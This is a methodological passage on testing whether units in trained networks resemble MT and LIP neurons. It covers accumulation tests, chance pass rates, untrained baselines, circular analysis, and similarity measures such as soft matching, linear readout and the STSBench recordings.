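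The control could also have tested the one-step slope. A unit with no memory beyond the four frames in its input can't accumulate evidence, but it would pass the regression whenever its response to a single sample varied with coherence. If the layer without memory had a pass rate near 72.9%, the regression would be measuring something other than accumulation. Wispinski and colleagues don't report that layer's pass rate.

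The supplement shows the longer traces for only five LSTM units from one network, each illustrating a different result of the regression, including a unit with no selectivity. The traces show that some units build up over time, but not what proportion do. They average only correct trials, and each trial contributes until its response or the median response time, whichever comes first, so the later part of a curve comes from the slower trials. A gradual build-up in the average also doesn't show whether the unit loses some of its total along the way. Calculating the ratio G for all 128 units would show both what proportion build up and whether they lose some of their total.

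### Separation by choice at 0% coherence

When the dots have no overall direction, LIP activity still differs between the two choices. One neuron recorded by Shadlen and Newsome averaged 32.4 spikes per second during the motion when the monkey went on to choose the target in the response field, and 17.5 when it chose the other target. With strong motion, the difference was larger (39.2 and 13.9). To test a unit for the same effect, the researcher splits the 0% coherence trials by the network's eventual choice and compares the unit's activity in the two groups at each time step.

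Shadlen and Newsome expressed this separation as a predictive index, the probability that a random response from trials with one choice exceeds a random response from trials with the other. It is 0.5 when the activity is unrelated to the choice and 1 when every response from the first choice exceeds every response from the second. Because the index depends only on which response is larger, it can be compared between neurons' spike counts and network units' activations, which have an arbitrary scale.

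A large separation at 0% coherence is good evidence that a neuron in a monkey reflects the decision, but it is weaker evidence for a unit in a network. Any particular set of random dots contains some chance motion to the left or right. The networks of Wispinski and colleagues have no internal noise and never chose at random in testing, so their choices on 0% trials must depend only on the dots and any fixed bias. A unit that only tracks the current motion will therefore also separate the choices a little, because the chance motion it tracks helped to determine them.

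The time course helps to distinguish the two kinds of unit. Suppose a network adds up nine independent samples of pure noise and chooses by the sign of the total. The table shows how often the sign of each unit's activity would predict the choice:

| Unit | Sample 1 | Sample 4 | Sample 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates | 61% | 73% | 100% |
| Follows the current sample | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The separation between a unit's activity for the two choices should therefore grow during the trial, as it does in LIP, so a significant difference at a single time is not enough. For one network that controlled an arm, Wispinski and colleagues plotted the activity of example units for each choice at 0% coherence, but they didn't measure the separation or how it changed.

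### Convergence before the response

For this test, the researcher aligns trials to the response instead of to motion onset. Activity that differed by coherence earlier in the trial should converge as the response approaches. In LIP, firing converges for both choices in the fixed-duration task, but only for choices into the response field in the reaction-time task. The researcher should therefore judge the unit against the LIP pattern for the task the network performs.

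A nonsignificant effect of coherence at the response doesn't establish convergence, since too few trials would produce the same result. Comparing the spread of activity across coherences at the response with the spread earlier in the trial is more informative. If average activity at three coherences is 12, 18 and 30 halfway through the trial and 40, 41 and 43 just before the response, the range has shrunk from 18 to 3.

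Even a perfect accumulator with a fixed bound may not end at exactly the same activity level for every motion strength, because a network updates in discrete steps. If the bound is 25, samples worth 4 cross it at 28, samples worth 10 at 30, and samples worth 20 at 40. Activity overshoots most when motion is strong, which can look like a collapsing bound, since that would also leave activity lowest when motion is weak. Before concluding that the bound collapses, the researcher should also look at activity one step before the response, or compare trials of different lengths at the same coherence.

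Convergence also can't establish accumulation. Under extrema detection, a single sample triggers the response if it is large enough. That last sample will be near or above the trigger level whatever the coherence, so a unit that follows the current sample will converge too, but without the gradual approach beforehand.

A neuron's preferred choice may change before the response. Meister and colleagues found 15 neurons that fired more for one choice during the motion, then more for the other between the end of the motion and the saccade. Two of the example neurons had persistent activity in the screening task and some dependence on coherence, so they would have qualified for an ordinary LIP average. A researcher who assigns each unit a single preferred choice for the whole trial will miss this pattern or cancel it out by averaging.

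### Persistence after the motion stops

Shadlen and Newsome found that LIP neurons continue to signal the choice during the delay between the motion and the go signal, for delays of up to 2 seconds. However, they had selected neurons that fired during a delay, so the result is partly a consequence of the selection. Likewise, if a researcher selects network units for persistent activity, finding persistence in the motion task is only weak additional evidence that they respond like LIP neurons.

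For units that nobody selected in this way, the test is very useful. Here are the same three invented units after three samples of 10, followed by blank frames:

| Unit | Last sample | 1 step later | 2 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Follows the current sample | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses half at each step | 17.5 | 8.75 | 4.4 |

A test of persistence must allow for the input window, because a network that receives the last four frames still has some dots in its input until the fourth blank frame. Activity before then may not require memory. In the task of Wispinski and colleagues, the dots stay on until the network responds, and the trial ends five video frames later. This leaves hardly any time with an empty input, and by then the network no longer needs to remember anything. The test would need blank frames before the response, and ideally a network trained to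 wait. A network that has never had to wait may lose its total during the blank frames. That would show that it lacks a lasting memory, but it may still have accumulated the evidence while the dots were moving.

So and Shadlen used a more demanding version that combines persistence with accumulation. They showed monkeys two 80-millisecond pulses of motion in the same direction, with independently varied strengths and an eye movement in between. After the first pulse, firing reflected its strength. The second pulse added to that level, even though the eye movement had interrupted the signal in individual neurons. When the gaze returned to its original position before the second pulse, the same neurons recovered the earlier total. In another version, the gaze stayed at its new position, and different neurons took over the total and updated it.

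A network can accumulate evidence without making eye movements. To test a unit for this, a researcher can give the network a sample worth 10, two blank steps, and then another sample worth 10. An accumulator ends at 20, a unit that follows the current sample ends at 10, and a unit that loses half its activity at each step ends at 11.25. The researcher should vary both samples and check that each affects the final activity, because a large response to the second alone would not show that the unit had kept the first.

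Single units may fail this test even when the network as a whole passes. In So and Shadlen's monkeys, no single neuron represented the decision through the entire trial, but the population did. In a recurrent network, the running total can also move from one unit to another, even without a change of gaze to trigger it. If individual units stop reflecting the first pulse, the researcher should check whether a weighted sum of activity across the whole layer still does. If so, the layer accumulates evidence, but this doesn't show that particular units behave like LIP neurons.

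## Setting baselines and counting the units that pass

The share of units that pass a test depends on both the test and the network. Wispinski and colleagues counted 75% of convolutional units and 72.9% of LSTM units as selective. To interpret these figures, a researcher needs to know how many units would pass by chance and how many would pass in an untrained network.

### Passing by chance

A unit whose activity is unrelated to coherence has a 5% chance of passing each of the two regressions, one per direction. If the two tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one is

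1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or 9.75%. That is about 6 of the 64 convolutional units and 12 of the 128 LSTM units.

Chance therefore accounts for little of the published totals. An unrelated unit fails both tests 90.25% of the time. Since 25% of the convolutional units failed both, at most 25 / 0.9025 = 27.7% of them can be unrelated to coherence. About a tenth of those would pass at least one test by chance, which is 2.7% of all the convolutional units. The same calculation gives 2.9% for the LSTM units. So activity varies with coherence in at least 70% of the units in each layer, provided the regressions treat the noise correctly. But the variation may be tiny, and it may have existed before training.

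### Single trials or condition means

With n data points, the smallest correlation that reaches significance is

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the critical value of the t statistic. If the regression for one direction uses all 3,500 single trials (500 at each of seven coherences), t is 1.96 and a correlation of 0.033 is enough. If it uses the seven condition means, t is 2.57 and the correlation has to reach about 0.75. In the first case coherence need explain only 0.1% of the variance, in the second 57%.

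The preprint describes a regression on "mean unit activity", which could be the mean over time within one trial or over all the trials in a condition. The difference can decide whether a unit passes. Suppose a unit's activity rises linearly with coherence up to 12.8% and then levels off. Its seven condition means correlate with coherence at only 0.63, so it would fail a regression on those means however little noise there is, but it would easily pass one on single trials.

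For a unit whose activity changes linearly with coherence, the two tests are closer than the values 0.033 and 0.75 suggest, because averaging 500 trials removes most of the noise. On single trials, such a unit typically reaches significance if its activity changes by 0.10 standard deviations between 0% and 100% coherence, where the standard deviation is measured across trials in one condition. With condition means, the change must be 0.13 standard deviations, so units that barely respond to coherence can pass either test.

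### Why effect size matters more than p

Spike counts are noisy and monkeys do a limited number of trials, so a very small effect in a neuron usually goes undetected. These networks have no internal noise, so their activity varies within a condition only because the dots vary, and researchers can run as many trials as they like. With 35,000 single trials per direction instead of 3,500, a correlation of 0.01 would be significant, so the pass rate would rise even though the network had not changed.

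An effect size doesn't grow with the number of trials in this way. One suitable measure is

d′ = (mean for rightward motion − mean for leftward motion) / standard deviation across trials

The invented convolutional unit from the worked case averages 5.05 for rightward motion and 4.65 for leftward motion at 100% coherence. If its standard deviation is 2, d′ is 0.2, and someone who saw only this unit's activity could guess the direction correctly on 54% of trials. With 500 trials per direction, the difference between the two averages would still be significant at about p = 0.002. If the standard deviation is 0.1, d′ is 4 and the guesses would be 98% correct. The preprint's supplement plots the spread across trials for one convolutional unit, so the researchers have the data to calculate d′.

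Researchers should choose a selectivity measure before they see the results, because different measures can give different results for the same units. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and got different estimates of how selective its units were.

### Selecting units and then plotting them

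In a circular analysis, researchers use the same data to select something and to draw conclusions about it. For example, they might pick out the units that respond to coherence and then present that response as a finding. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes circular analysis.

If the researcher selects units by their seven condition means and then plots the same means, every plotted unit will have a correlation above 0.75 or below −0.75, because the selection required it. Even if no unit in the layer responds to coherence, the correlations of those that pass will average 0.83 in absolute value. On new trials, the same units' correlations will average 0.

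A researcher can avoid this by holding out some trials. With 500 trials per condition, they can use 250 to select units and assign preferred directions, and the other 250 to plot and measure those units. If about 12 unrelated LSTM units pass the regression in the first half, the expected number that pass it again in the second half is less than one.

Choosing an example unit because its curve looks like a published MT curve is also a form of selection. Held-out trials can confirm that the unit's curve is real, but not that it is typical. It is better to plot every unit, or to rank the units by effect size and say where the example falls.

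### The network is the independent sample

Units in one network have the same training history and mostly the same inputs, so 64 units are not 64 independent observations. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) calls the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication". Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In an example from Makin and Orban de Xivry, a correlation based on one measurement from each of 10 people must reach 0.63 to be significant. Pooling two measurements from each person lowers the threshold to 0.44, although there are still only 10 people.

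Suppose two trained networks have 64 units each, and 90% of units pass in one and 50% in the other. The overall pass rate is 70%. Its standard error is 4 percentage points if we treat the 128 units as independent, but 20 points if we treat the two networks as the sample.

The preprint's sample is ten networks, and the standard error for the convolutional units is 1.4 points. Treating all 640 units as independent would have given 1.7, so the mistake would have made little difference here. That might not hold for another measure, and readers can check only if the paper gives the result for each network. Ten networks are also a small sample. If all ten have some property, up to 26% of networks trained the same way could lack it, at 95% confidence (0.74 to the 10th power is 0.05). The same reasoning applies to neurons, which come from a few animals, and differences between those animals limit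 how good a match anyone can expect.

### What random weights can do

A unit with random weights may respond to coherence by accident, and it will do so just as reliably on held-out trials. Testing on held-out trials therefore doesn't show that training produced the response.

This could easily happen in the convolutional units of Wispinski and colleagues. Suppose a random kernel has an offset of zero, a weight of 0.5 on a pixel in the oldest frame, and a weight of −0.3 three pixels to the right in the newest frame, where a dot that jumps right reappears. If a dot jumps right, one position of the kernel covers both appearances and gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the dot reappears somewhere else, one position gives 0.5 and another gives −0.3. The network replaces the negative value with zero, so the total is 0.5. Rightward motion therefore lowers this unit's activity. If both weights have the same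 sign, the total is the same wherever the dot reappears.

A 5-by-5-pixel kernel contains ten such pairs of weights for rightward jumps and ten for leftward jumps. A random kernel would be unaffected by rightward coherence only if the signs matched in all ten rightward pairs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. So nearly every random kernel should respond to coherence in both directions, usually more steeply in one than in the other. This is only a calculation, and it assumes one-pixel dots on a background of zero, but it means that the pass rate before training could be higher than the 75% found afterwards. In such random units both slopes would almost always be negative, so the opposite slopes of the preprint's example unit are better evidence of learning than the pass rate is.

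An untrained LSTM layer receives random mixtures of these sums, so many of its units should also vary with coherence after one sample, but they should be much worse at accumulating. When the summed input to a gate is near zero, the gate is half open, so an untrained unit loses about half its cell state at each step. Its ratio G(12), the effect of coherence after 12 samples divided by the effect after one, would be about 2. Some software starts the forget gate at about 0.73, which raises the ratio to 3.6, still far below the 12 of a perfect accumulator.

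To measure the untrained baseline, a researcher can restore each network's starting weights, hold its action at "wait", and repeat the analysis with the same videos. Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their distribution but destroys their arrangement. Jang, Kim and colleagues did this with AlexNet in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020). The researcher should then compare the trained and untrained networks in a single test, rather than check whether each group's effect is significant on its own.

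### Number units in untrained networks

Research on number selectivity shows how much an untrained baseline can change a conclusion. In 2019, Khaled Nasr and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise objects, then showed it 336 images, each containing 1 to 30 items. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activity depended significantly on the number of items (p < 0.01) but not on their appearance or the interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. The tuning curves of these units closely resembled those of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex.

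Zhang and Wu, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on the same kind of network with random weights. In that network, 12.8% of units passed, and these units also had monkey-like tuning curves. In the trained network, the pass rate fell to about 2% when they used 20 images per condition instead of seven, and to zero when they used 80. They concluded that the original result came from using too few images.

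The untrained result is a serious problem for the claim that learning to recognise objects produced the number units. The explanation that there were too few images is less convincing. Only 0.98% of unrelated units (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99) should pass by chance, which is about 370 units, or roughly a tenth of the number found. The criterion also requires two nonsignificant results, which become rarer with more images because even a slight effect of appearance becomes significant. The falling pass rate therefore shows that the units were not fully independent of appearance, but they may still have responded to number. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to classify number, 68.4% of its units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 images per condition.

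Brandes, Groot and Alhama later ran a test with 16,000 images of everyday objects. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, they report that 0.39% of units passed in a network trained on objects and 0.05% in one trained on number. Both are below the 0.98% expected from units that respond to nothing, which suggests that most units failed because appearance affected them. Yet the network trained on number classified number far better than chance. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the information lies in patterns of activity across many units.

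A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, sees tuning in untrained networks as a discovery about innate abilities. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes a study by Gwangsu Kim and colleagues in which number-selective units arose in networks with random weights. The network could use these units' responses to compare two numbers, even when the size or total area of the items suggested the wrong answer. The team traced the tuning to chance combinations of earlier units whose activity only rose or only fell as the number of items increased.

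In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), from the same group, reported a similar result for faces. They tested 100 randomly weighted copies of AlexNet. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58%) responded significantly more to faces than to other images. The threshold was p < 0.001 without correction for the number of units, so chance alone would produce at most about 43 such units. The selected units also responded more to new sets of faces, and less to faces that had been cut up and rearranged. Their selectivity was broadly similar to that of monkey neurons. The difference was not significant in one test (p = 0.08), but the distributions differed significantly in another (p = 0.0002).

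The evidence for tuning without training is stronger for faces than for number, because Baek and colleagues retested the selected units with new images. This evidence is a problem for anyone claiming that training on a task produces brain-like units, since the same tuning in a trained network would have looked like a result of the training.

A trained network may not rely on the units that were tuned before training. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* trained a network on number, then disconnected the units that had been number-sensitive before training and had kept their preferred number. Accuracy stayed at 99.7% without those units, but fell to 25% when only those units were kept. So even if the same proportion of units passes before and after training, training may still have changed the network.

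### Grid cells and the choices behind them

An untrained baseline shows whether training matters, but not whether the task is responsible, since the result may depend on some other choice the researchers made. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal reaches one of a set of places arranged in a triangular lattice. Several groups had reported grid-like units in networks trained on path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Path integration is a form of accumulation, so the case is close to that of LIP-like units.

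In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. The criterion was lenient, since a network counted if just one unit had a high enough grid score. The search also concentrated on settings that had produced grids before.

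Whether grid-like units appeared depended mostly on how a network had to report its position. They didn't appear when the target outputs were coordinates, or units that each responded most at one place with activity falling off smoothly around it. They appeared when each target unit also had a zone of inhibition around its preferred place, but only for particular shapes of that zone. In one search of 1,086 runs with a related shape, a single run beat the usual grid scores, and two others that differed from it only in their random seed did not. The spacing of the grids depended on the width of the targets, which the researchers had set. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a series of earlier papers described one target formula while the code used another, and that the published formula did not produce grids.

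*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, defends the link between grid cells and path integration. It uses the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why networks whose activity cannot be negative develop hexagonal grids, and reports that trained networks fit neural responses better than hand-designed models. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin. Their *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) repeats their wider argument that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers put it in separately.

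Researchers still disagree about the role of path integration in producing grid cells. In *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024), grid cells appeared even after the researchers removed the velocity input, which the model needed to integrate its path. The paper concludes that path integration is not sufficient for grid cells, but the result shows more directly that it is not necessary. A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), is more favourable to path integration. It describes several models in which training on path integration produced a module of grid cells, meaning a group with the same spacing. The brain has several modules, but Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that almost all their networks learned only one.

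The review also mentions concerns that the units in one early model were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, which can be generated without a network. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) recommends this general kind of comparison, in which researchers build existing knowledge into a benchmark model and test whether a proposed discovery goes beyond it. For LIP-like units, one benchmark would be random noise smoothed until it varies as slowly as the units do, since slow noise can look like a ramp.

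Wispinski and colleagues chose their network's settings "through an informal search". They planned to reject networks that scored no better than 80.3%, but all ten in each main group scored higher. The units' pass rates are stable across random seeds, but they come from a single design. Attributing the passing units to the task would also require pass rates for other designs that learn it, for example with larger kernels, without the sum over the whole image, or with ordinary recurrent units in place of LSTM units.

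### A reporting checklist

1. State the test, the threshold, the number of data points, and whether each point is a time step, a trial or a condition mean.
2. Give the pass rate expected by chance next to the observed one.
3. Give the distribution of effect sizes for all units, including those that failed.
4. If the criterion requires any nonsignificant result, repeat the test with fewer and with more trials.
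5. Say which trials served to select the units and which to plot and measure them.
6. Explain how you chose each example unit, and where it ranks among the others.
7. Report results for each trained network, and calculate the uncertainty across networks.
8. Run the same analysis on untrained copies and report the difference, with a confidence interval.
9. List the designs and settings you tried, including networks you rejected, and give the pass rate for every design that learned the task.

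## Measuring the match between units and recorded neurons

A researcher with recordings can calculate a score for the match instead of judging by eye whether two curves look alike. The units and the neurons must have responded to the same stimuli. Each unit's responses form a list of numbers, one for each stimulus or for each stimulus and time bin, and so do each neuron's. The usual measures differ in how much freedom they allow in combining the units' lists to approximate a neuron's. A network can score almost perfectly on one measure and poorly on another, so a score means little unless the researcher names the measure.

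### One-to-one matching, soft matching and linear readout

One-to-one matching pairs each unit with a single neuron, without combining units. A program searches for the pairing with the highest average correlation. This measure does not capture any signal spread over several units. If there are more neurons than units, it also excludes the unpaired neurons.

The program should pair units with neurons using one set of stimuli and score the pairs using another, because picking the best match from many units inflates the correlation by chance. With 40 stimuli, the best of 64 units whose activity is pure noise will correlate with a given neuron at about 0.37.

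Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced in 2024, handles populations of different sizes by letting a neuron divide its match among several units. Thobani and colleagues give the score as

score = Σ T_ij · C_ij

where C_ij is the correlation between unit i and neuron j, and T_ij is the weight of that pair. The program chooses the weights that give the highest score, but every unit must receive the same total weight, and so must every neuron. With two units and three neurons, each unit's weights add up to 1/2 and each neuron's to 1/3. Here is an invented example, with the best weights in brackets:

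| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 0.9 (1/3) | 0.8 (1/6) | 0.1 (0) |
| Unit Q | 0.2 (0) | 0.3 (1/6) | 0.7 (1/3) |

The score is 0.72. Neuron 2 closely resembles unit P, but half of its weight goes to unit Q because P's weight is already fully assigned. Soft matching therefore also lowers a network's score when it has the right kinds of unit in the wrong proportions. Like one-to-one matching, it misses signals that exist only in a combination of units.

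Linear readout predicts a neuron's activity from a weighted sum of many units:

predicted rate = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Researchers usually fit the readout's weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. The readout can recover a signal however the network has spread it across units, and it can give little weight to units that don't help the prediction. If two units in a layer of 128 behave like MT neurons and the other 126 follow the colour of the background, the readout may still predict every MT neuron perfectly.

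All three measures disregard scale and offset. The example convolutional unit of Wispinski and colleagues varies only between 4.6 and 5.1, but it would correlate perfectly with a neuron whose firing rate followed the same pattern between 5 and 40 spikes per second. The direction index is needed to detect that difference.

A demanding test of a linear readout needs many different stimuli, so random dots alone are a poor one. The seven coherences and two directions give only 13 different conditions, since 0% has no direction. A weighted sum of 64 units can usually fit 13 averages exactly, even if they are random numbers. Holding back some conditions for testing prevents this, but the test is weak if the neuron and the units are both nearly linear in coherence, because a single unit will then predict the missing conditions. Adding time bins doesn't help much, because responses in neighbouring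 bins are nearly the same.

### Why a perfect readout can hide the direction signal

Suppose a network has two units. Unit A has an activity of 10 for rightward motion and 2 for leftward motion, and unit B has the reverse. A second network contains two mixtures of these units:

S = (A + B)/√2

D = (A − B)/√2

| Unit | Rightward | Leftward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 10 | −8 |
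| S | 8.49 | 8.49 | 0 |
| D | 5.66 | −5.66 | 11.31 |

S carries no direction signal at all. Yet the two networks predict any neuron equally well by linear readout, because every weighted sum of A and B is also a weighted sum of S and D:

w_A · A + w_B · B = [(w_A + w_B)/√2] · S + [(w_A − w_B)/√2] · D

Suppose a neuron fires 30 spikes per second for rightward motion and 6 for leftward. The prediction from the first network is 3 · A. The prediction from the second is 2.12 · S + 2.12 · D, which gives 18 + 12 = 30 for rightward motion and 18 − 12 = 6 for leftward. More stimuli would not distinguish the networks, because the two predictions are equal for every stimulus. Ridge regression would not distinguish them either, because the squared weights sum to 9 in both networks. Only rescaling each unit before the fit would make the penalties differ.

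One-to-one matching does separate the two networks. If we add a second neuron that fires 6 spikes per second for rightward motion and 30 for leftward, A and B each correlate perfectly with one of the neurons, so the average correlation is 1. In the second network, D matches the first neuron perfectly, but S never changes and contributes nothing, so the average is 0.5. A good readout score is therefore evidence that a layer contains the information in the neurons, but not that its individual units behave like them.

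Models with similar prediction scores can also differ in how closely their units match recorded neurons. Vafaii, Yates and Butts, in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, trained variational autoencoders on artificial optic flow, the pattern of motion that reaches the eye as an observer and nearby objects move. A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a set of numbers, called latents, from which it can reconstruct the input. In the hierarchical version, the latents form several levels. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) compares such models with 141 MT neurons. The hierarchical and ordinary versions predicted the neurons' responses about equally well, but individual latents in the hierarchical version aligned more closely with individual neurons.

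The two networks are interchangeable only as long as nothing removes negative values. D is negative for leftward motion, but firing rates cannot be negative, and many networks replace negative values with zero. Suppose weak leftward motion gives A = 4 and B = 8, so that S is still 8.49 and D is −2.83. After the replacement, S is 8.49 and D is 0 for both weak and strong leftward motion. The second network's units therefore no longer distinguish the two, although B still does (8 against 10).

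### DorsalNet and STSBench

The best-known comparison of this kind for motion areas is a 2021 paper by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, who introduced DorsalNet, a network that learned to estimate an observer's own movement from video. They compared it with a network trained to recognise human actions and with a bank of 3D Gabor filters, which are patches of drifting stripes that fade towards the edges. They concluded that the dorsal stream, the chain of visual areas that includes MT, is optimised for estimating self-motion.

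The largest collection of dorsal-stream responses to natural video before *STSBENCH* contained 45 MT neurons, according to that paper (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The STSBENCH dataset has 2,244 neurons from two monkeys, mainly in MT and the neighbouring medial superior temporal area (MST). The monkeys kept their gaze on a spot while about 4,500 video clips, filmed from a person's point of view, played for 200 milliseconds each.

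Trepka and colleagues gave each neuron its own linear readout from a network's features. A full set of weights would be enormous, so they split it into weights for features and weights for places. With 32 feature maps, 5 time steps and an 8-by-8 grid, for example, this reduces 10,240 weights to 160 + 64 = 224. They fitted the weights to as many as 3,822 clips per session and tested them on 40 others. The score was

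R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the neuron's mean)

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

For each set of features, the table gives the score of the best layer and image size:

| Source of the features | R² |
|---|---|
| Five-layer network trained on the neurons | 0.338 |
| Network trained to recognise actions | 0.303 |
| DorsalNet | 0.289 |
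| Three-layer network trained on the neurons | 0.276 |
| Gabor filters | 0.266 |
| One-layer network trained on the neurons | 0.206 |
| Network trained to recognise objects in still images | 0.185 |

The five-layer network did best, and Trepka and colleagues infer that the older models miss something about MT and MST. The number of layers mattered, up to about five. The networks with one and three layers scored lower than DorsalNet, even though they were trained on the neurons.

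These results weaken the case for self-motion as the goal of the dorsal stream, because features learned from recognising actions predicted the neurons slightly better. They don't settle the matter, because the two networks also differ in size and training videos, so the training task may not explain the difference of 0.014. The published standard errors are only about 0.004, but they may be too small because they appear to treat neurons from two animals as independent.

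The choice of layer affected the score much more than the choice between these two tasks. With input 112 pixels wide, the action network's score fell from 0.301 in the first layer to 0.082 in the fourth. Someone who tested only the last layer would have concluded that recognising actions has little to do with MT.

The object network in the bottom row received only the first frame of each clip, so it had no motion information, yet it reached more than half of the best score. Some of that score may come from scenes in which a single frame suggests how the camera is moving, but MT and MST neurons also respond to features such as contrast and the position of edges. A respectable R² on natural video is therefore not evidence that a network extracts motion. Comparing it with a single-frame baseline shows how much of the score depends on motion.

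The neurons carried information about motion. Trepka and colleagues used a linear readout to predict the average direction of motion in each clip from the neurons' activity. The predicted and true directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.923, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The eight neurons that contributed most to the readout each had a clear preferred direction.

The five-layer network is the best available predictor of these neurons, but its units are not MT analogues in the sense the worked case requires, because Trepka and colleagues trained it to reproduce the recordings. It is useful as a benchmark, since it shows that a network of modest size can predict the responses at least this well. DorsalNet reaches 86% of its score without having learned its features from neurons. In the one-layer version of Trepka and colleagues' network, 10 of the 32 filters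 resembled drifting Gabor patches, as the textbook account of MT would suggest, but many responded to colour, which that account leaves out.

Wispinski and colleagues could use these recordings to test their convolutional units, although a network trained only on dots may respond strangely to natural video. Their units also sum over the whole image, so a readout could not select the part of the image each neuron responds to. The recordings contain no decisions and no LIP neurons, so they can't test the LSTM units. Each clip also yields only one firing rate, counted over 200 milliseconds, so there is no build-up of firing to compare.

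### Whether accuracy on the task improves the match

In object recognition, networks that classify images more accurately have generally been better at predicting the responses of neurons in the ventral stream, the visual areas concerned with objects. Results from MSTd, the dorsal part of MST, suggest that the same is not true of motion. Neurons in MSTd receive input from MT and respond to optic flow, such as the expanding pattern an observer sees when moving forward.

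Layton and Steinmetz (2024), in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, trained several networks to report an observer's direction of travel and rotation from optic flow. They compared them with a model that has a different goal, non-negative matrix factorisation (NNMF). It starts with a table A of the activity of 9,000 simulated MT neurons and approximates it as

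A ≈ H · W

where no entry in any table may be negative. H holds the activity of the model's MSTd units, and W holds their connections from MT. The model's only goal is to reconstruct its input from a small number of additive parts.

The standard convolutional network misjudged the direction of travel by an average of 5.5 degrees when translation and rotation were combined. The NNMF model's errors were about twice as large as those of the least accurate networks in the comparison. Yet Layton and Steinmetz concluded that the NNMF model's units were more like MSTd neurons in almost every analysis. For instance, many units in the convolutional network preferred backward travel, but few of the neurons did. Some also preferred several unrelated axes of rotation, while the neurons preferred one.

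This conclusion depends on how one measures the match. Layton and Steinmetz mostly compared the shapes of distributions by eye, and some of their own figures favour the convolutional network. These are the percentages of neurons or units whose preferred direction of travel lay within 30 degrees of each axis:

| | Left–right | Forward–backward | Up–down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTd neurons | 19% | 7% | 25% |
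| Convolutional network | 13% | 8% | 25% |
| NNMF model | 7% | 0.4% | 44% |

The convolutional network is closer to the neurons on all three axes, but the middle column combines forward and backward units, which hides the network's excess of backward units. Tuning strength doesn't distinguish the models. On an index from 0 to 1, the neurons averaged 0.48, and the medians were 0.53 for the convolutional network and 0.55 for the NNMF model. None of these comparisons used the responses of individual neurons to individual stimuli, so they show whether a model has the right mix of preferences, not whether any unit would predict a neuron's responses.

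A later comparison of 54 networks varied the goal and the input separately. A network's accuracy at estimating self-motion did not predict how well it matched MSTd. Networks that learned to reconstruct their input matched it best, but only when that input came from simulated MT neurons rather than raw optic flow. Forcing the activity to be sparse or non-negative often made the match worse, so these constraints probably don't explain the NNMF model's success. Layton (2026), in *What Do Deep Neural Networks Reveal About the Neural Mechanisms of Self-Motion*, suggests that efficiency may matter more than accuracy in the brain's representation.

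Other explanations are possible. Lyon and Layton (2025), in *The influence of realistic optic flow and ecological self-motion statistics*, point out that most studies use optic flow from sparse dot displays, which is very different from what an observer sees in the real world. A network trained on these displays may develop the wrong preferences whatever task it is trained on. People also make errors of 10 to 15 degrees when translation and rotation are combined, so a network trained to be as accurate as possible may be solving a harder problem than the monkey does.

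A network's good performance on a task does not show that its units match neurons in MT or LIP, so the match has to be measured separately. The networks of Wispinski and colleagues learned the random-dot task well, but that gives little reason to expect their units to fit recorded neurons better than those of a less accurate network.

### How high a score could be

An R² of 0.338 sounds low, but neurons are noisy, and even a perfect model would score less than 1. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get. To estimate it, a researcher repeats each stimulus, splits the repeats into two halves, and correlates the neuron's average responses in one half with those in the other. If this correlation is ρ, the reliability of the average over all repeats is

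2ρ / (1 + ρ)

which is also the highest R² that a model can expect.

Trepka and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses had a correlation above 0.5 between separate sets of repeats. If the sets were halves, the ceiling is 1/1.5 = 0.67 for a neuron at the cut-off and higher for the rest. The five-layer network therefore captures at most about half of what a perfect model could predict.

Even a perfect model of one monkey's neurons would not perfectly match another's. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that a model should match an animal as well as another animal does. To test this, the researcher predicts each animal's neurons first from those of the other animals and then from the model, using the same method. The accuracy of the first prediction is the between-animal ceiling.

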